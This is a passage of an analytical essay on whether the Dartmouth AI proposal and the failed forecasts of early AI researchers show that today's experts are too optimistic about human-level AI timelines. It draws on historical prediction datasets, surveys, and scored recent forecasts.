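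Self-improvement is the least complete of the four. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment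 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic wrote in June that it did not yet have a system that could design and develop its own successor without people. The Dartmouth proposal set a lower bar, aiming only for machines that could "improve themselves". AI systems that write much of the code used to develop later versions arguably do this already, although people still direct the work.

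### Whether anyone described intelligence precisely

These results only partly support the proposal's conjecture that people can in principle describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If the conjecture means that people must first work out and write down how language or abstraction works, recent progress did not come that way. Engineers trained large networks on data, and as Petrovic notes, nobody has precisely described the representations inside those networks.

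The conjecture also covers "every aspect of learning", and it is more accurate there. A training procedure precisely describes one way to learn, and a computer follows it exactly. The trained network is a complete list of numbers and operations, even if no person can read it as an explanation. So machines can simulate many features of intelligence from exact instructions, as the authors supposed, but people did not need to understand each feature first. It is still unknown whether people could ever write the kind of description McCarthy wanted.

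## Whether the case shows that AI experts are usually too optimistic

People who cite Dartmouth against present-day forecasts argue that the founders of AI were overconfident about how quickly they would succeed, and that today's experts are in much the same position. They conclude that when an expert predicts human-level AI within a few years, we should expect it later. This is an outside view, with the founders' forecasts as the reference class.

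Silva argues in *We Have Been Here Before* that AI experts are usually too optimistic, using the Dartmouth proposal, Simon and Minsky as the main examples. Silva describes a recurring pattern in which a technology works under controlled conditions, and brilliant advocates then predict a transformation and underestimate how far impressive results in one domain are from general ability. Silva sees the same pattern in fusion energy and virtual reality, and adds that Elon Musk has predicted complete self-driving every year since 2016.

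The Dartmouth proposal contains no date for human-level AI, so it is little evidence that the founders' timeline predictions were too short. Evidence for that claim has to come from the fifteen years that followed.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the talk.

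I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptographer, gave dates for something closer to human-level AI. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his central date had become about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970.

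Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Both phrases are imprecise, but he was wrong on any ordinary reading of them. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to him the much bolder forecast that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser, who collected these forecasts, gives good reasons to distrust the article. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could roam the moon for months.

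Other researchers were more cautious, including Shannon, who co-wrote the proposal. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer from any that existed. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The evidence on McCarthy conflicts. Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, but by 1977 McCarthy was saying it would take "five to 500 years".

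The optimists did not persuade everyone, either. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky both tried to convince John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, to be more hopeful about computers. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and asked whether he would live long enough to see Minsky's bets settled. Muehlhauser thinks that he himself might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

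Several leading researchers were badly over-optimistic between 1957 and 1970. It is harder to tell whether most of their colleagues shared this optimism, because most early publications on AI contained no forecasts of how fast the field would move.

### Ninety-five published timelines

The largest collection of old forecasts comes from a search commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. The search found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which included timelines. Armstrong and colleagues report that over a third of these 95 placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Experts and non-experts both showed this tendency, and so did the forecasters whose predicted dates had already passed. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts,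 so expertise made no visible difference.

The figures seem to confirm the familiar joke that AI is always 20 years away. People who name the same interval whatever the year are probably not basing it on the state of the technology, but the interval can still be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, will always give a median wait of 20 years.

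*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, also objects to treating failed forecasts as a guide to the rest. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of the failed forecasts were for 10 years, although only a third of all forecasts were. Because short forecasts fail first, failed forecasts should have shorter intervals than the full set even if people's forecasting habits never change. If the intervals are similar, later forecasters must have been giving shorter ones than earlier forecasters did. Resemblance to past failures is therefore not good evidence that recent forecasts share their faults.

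According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results that had been counted as single forecasts, and entries collected in a biased way, and by adding a few that were missing. This left 65 forecasts. Those from before and after 2000 were similar, but the six from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of six random forecasts all falling below the median is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, so the early optimism was probably real, though the evidence for it is only six forecasts.

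Even the 65 forecasts are not independent. Muehlhauser counted five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists co-founded MIRI, and MIRI created the website that published most of the interviews. People searching in other circles might have found quite different forecasts.

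### The survey of 1972

A survey avoids some of these problems because it also includes people who would not have volunteered a forecast. The earliest known survey on human-level AI dates from 1972, and Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported it the next year. The participants were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About 27% expected a machine of adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

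*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) gives the median as fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys. Grace concludes that researchers "didn't just predict 'twenty years' every year since Dartmouth". The median is rough because the survey seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who thought 35 may have chosen 50. If the middle group's true estimates were spread evenly from 20 to 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. That is still much longer than the 24 years Good gave in 1970.

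Grace counts 63 respondents instead of 67. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* quotes Michie's phrase "of those replying" about another question, which suggests that some participants skipped questions. Most likely, 63 of the 67 answered the question about timing. Either number far exceeds the eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the original MIRI dataset. Grace points out that if the survey respondents and the other forecasters disagreed, the famous optimists would be the outliers.

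The survey is evidence about the years after Dartmouth, not 1955. Its participants had watched the field for sixteen years and may have been more hopeful at the start. AI Impacts does not appear to have published an analysis of the proposal itself.

Later history also suggests that experts learned from the early failures. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The MIRI search found only three individual forecasts of it from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated computer power. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. In 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn their colleagues against inflated expectations.

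### Why short forecasts are easier to find

Part of the gap between the 1972 survey and the famous quotations is probably a selection effect. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People who expect human-level AI in ten years have more reason to write a book than people who expect it in a century, because their prediction is surprising and urgent. People who are optimistic about a field are also more likely to join it and become its experts.

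People who compile forecasts can also introduce bias. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. The dataset counted Kurzweil's position as a prediction, but not Kapor's.

AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people to estimate the size of the effect. The median date was 2062 among the AI researchers Kruel interviewed and 2051 among those who made public statements. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, however, the public statements were slightly later, with a median of 2033 against 2031 in the interviews. AI Impacts estimates that the bias is less than a decade. That is too small to explain Good's forecasts, which were decades early, but it matters for a forecast of ten or fifteen years.

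Writers who retell this history add a further selection, because those looking for a warning choose the forecasts that failed most clearly. Silva, for example, quotes Minsky's "within a generation" but not Shannon's doubts. This comparison cannot measure the effect of that selection.

### What experts expect now

The second step of the argument assumes that today's experts resemble the founders, particularly in expecting human-level AI soon, but many do not expect it soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the most recent large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace's team carried out the survey in 2023 and received answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted.

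A smaller but newer survey found a similar date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 2047.

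These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it does not. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. This happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the panel's unconditional median is roughly 2057 or 2058.

Prediction markets and models based on computing power give shorter timelines, with central estimates in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median for the first general AI system fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The expected wait therefore shrank from 33 years to eight, unlike a forecast that always puts AI twenty years away. Individual forecasters have changed their estimates too. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, writes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have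 changed since* that his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median in 2018 was 2070.

Large revisions can mean that people are responding to evidence, but they also show how uncertain the earlier dates were. The median date in the researchers' survey moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. At least one of the two medians must be far from the truth, and if the 2023 median is right, the researchers surveyed in 2022 were too pessimistic.

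### Forecasts scored against outcomes

Researchers can't yet score forecasts for 2047, but they have scored some shorter-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

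The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. So they did not underestimate technology in general, and people's errors about one technology are a poor guide to their errors about another.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also scored the forecasts of a second group, 421 people who had answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. They therefore resemble the people the Dartmouth argument is meant to warn about.

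| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
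| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were nearly right about two benchmarks, too low on two others and too high on a fifth. They underestimated revenue by almost half and greatly overestimated public concern. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. Epoch AI takes the revenue result as a sign that AI may be "an even bigger deal than we thought", which is the opposite of the lesson Silva draws.

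These results count against a general rule that people who work on AI overestimate its progress, but neither study shows that short timelines are right. Someone can predict next year's test scores well and still misjudge how much ability remains to be built. Simon, for example, might have correctly forecast the next theorem-proving program and still made that mistake. The tournament also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views about long-term risks.

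### What has changed since 1955

The four authors had a few small machines and simulations to extrapolate from, and no measurements of progress on the problems they named. Forecasters today have both working systems and trends. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on realistic text-based tasks over 60,000 times. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the AI success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If such trends continue, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. This forecast can be checked, although it covers only text-based work of "minimally sufficient quality".

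Feedback is also faster, at least for short forecasts. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for one new model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts could see within weeks that their estimate was probably too low, whereas Good had to wait until the 1970s to learn that he was wrong.

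Extending a trend can also produce a wrong forecast, but forecasters have trouble doing better. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that experts should build simple models and forecast from those instead of relying on their own judgement. Forecasters still have no feedback on the date of human-level AI itself, and extending a trend to that point requires judging what level of performance would count as human-level.

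That target is still as unclear as "a significant advance" was. In the 2023 survey, its median forecast was 2047, but researchers asked instead when all occupations would be fully automatable gave a median of 2116. Part of the 69-year gap may reflect how people understood the questions, but the gap is much too large for anyone to treat either date as precise. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that the forecasts are rough estimates and that wording affects the answers.

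People seeking funding still have reasons to promise a lot, as the four Dartmouth proposers did when they wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation. Silva argues that technologies need loud advocates to attract capital, and the sums involved are now far larger than $13,500. But incentives can also favour caution. Powell (2023) describes a 1972 conference at Lake Como where McCarthy, Michie and other researchers said it was "too early" to speculate about the effects of their work on society. Powell thinks this was disingenuous, partly because their funding was under threat. A reader who knows only that a forecaster has something to gain therefore cannot tell whether to move the predicted date earlier or later.

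The third step, moving the date later, requires an estimate of how much later. Simon predicted that chess would take ten years, and it took forty. But multiplying every current forecast by four would assume that forecasters still make his mistake, and recent forecasts that have been scored mostly made the opposite one, expecting slower progress than actually occurred. The early failures are a better reason to widen the range of possible dates than to move all of them later.
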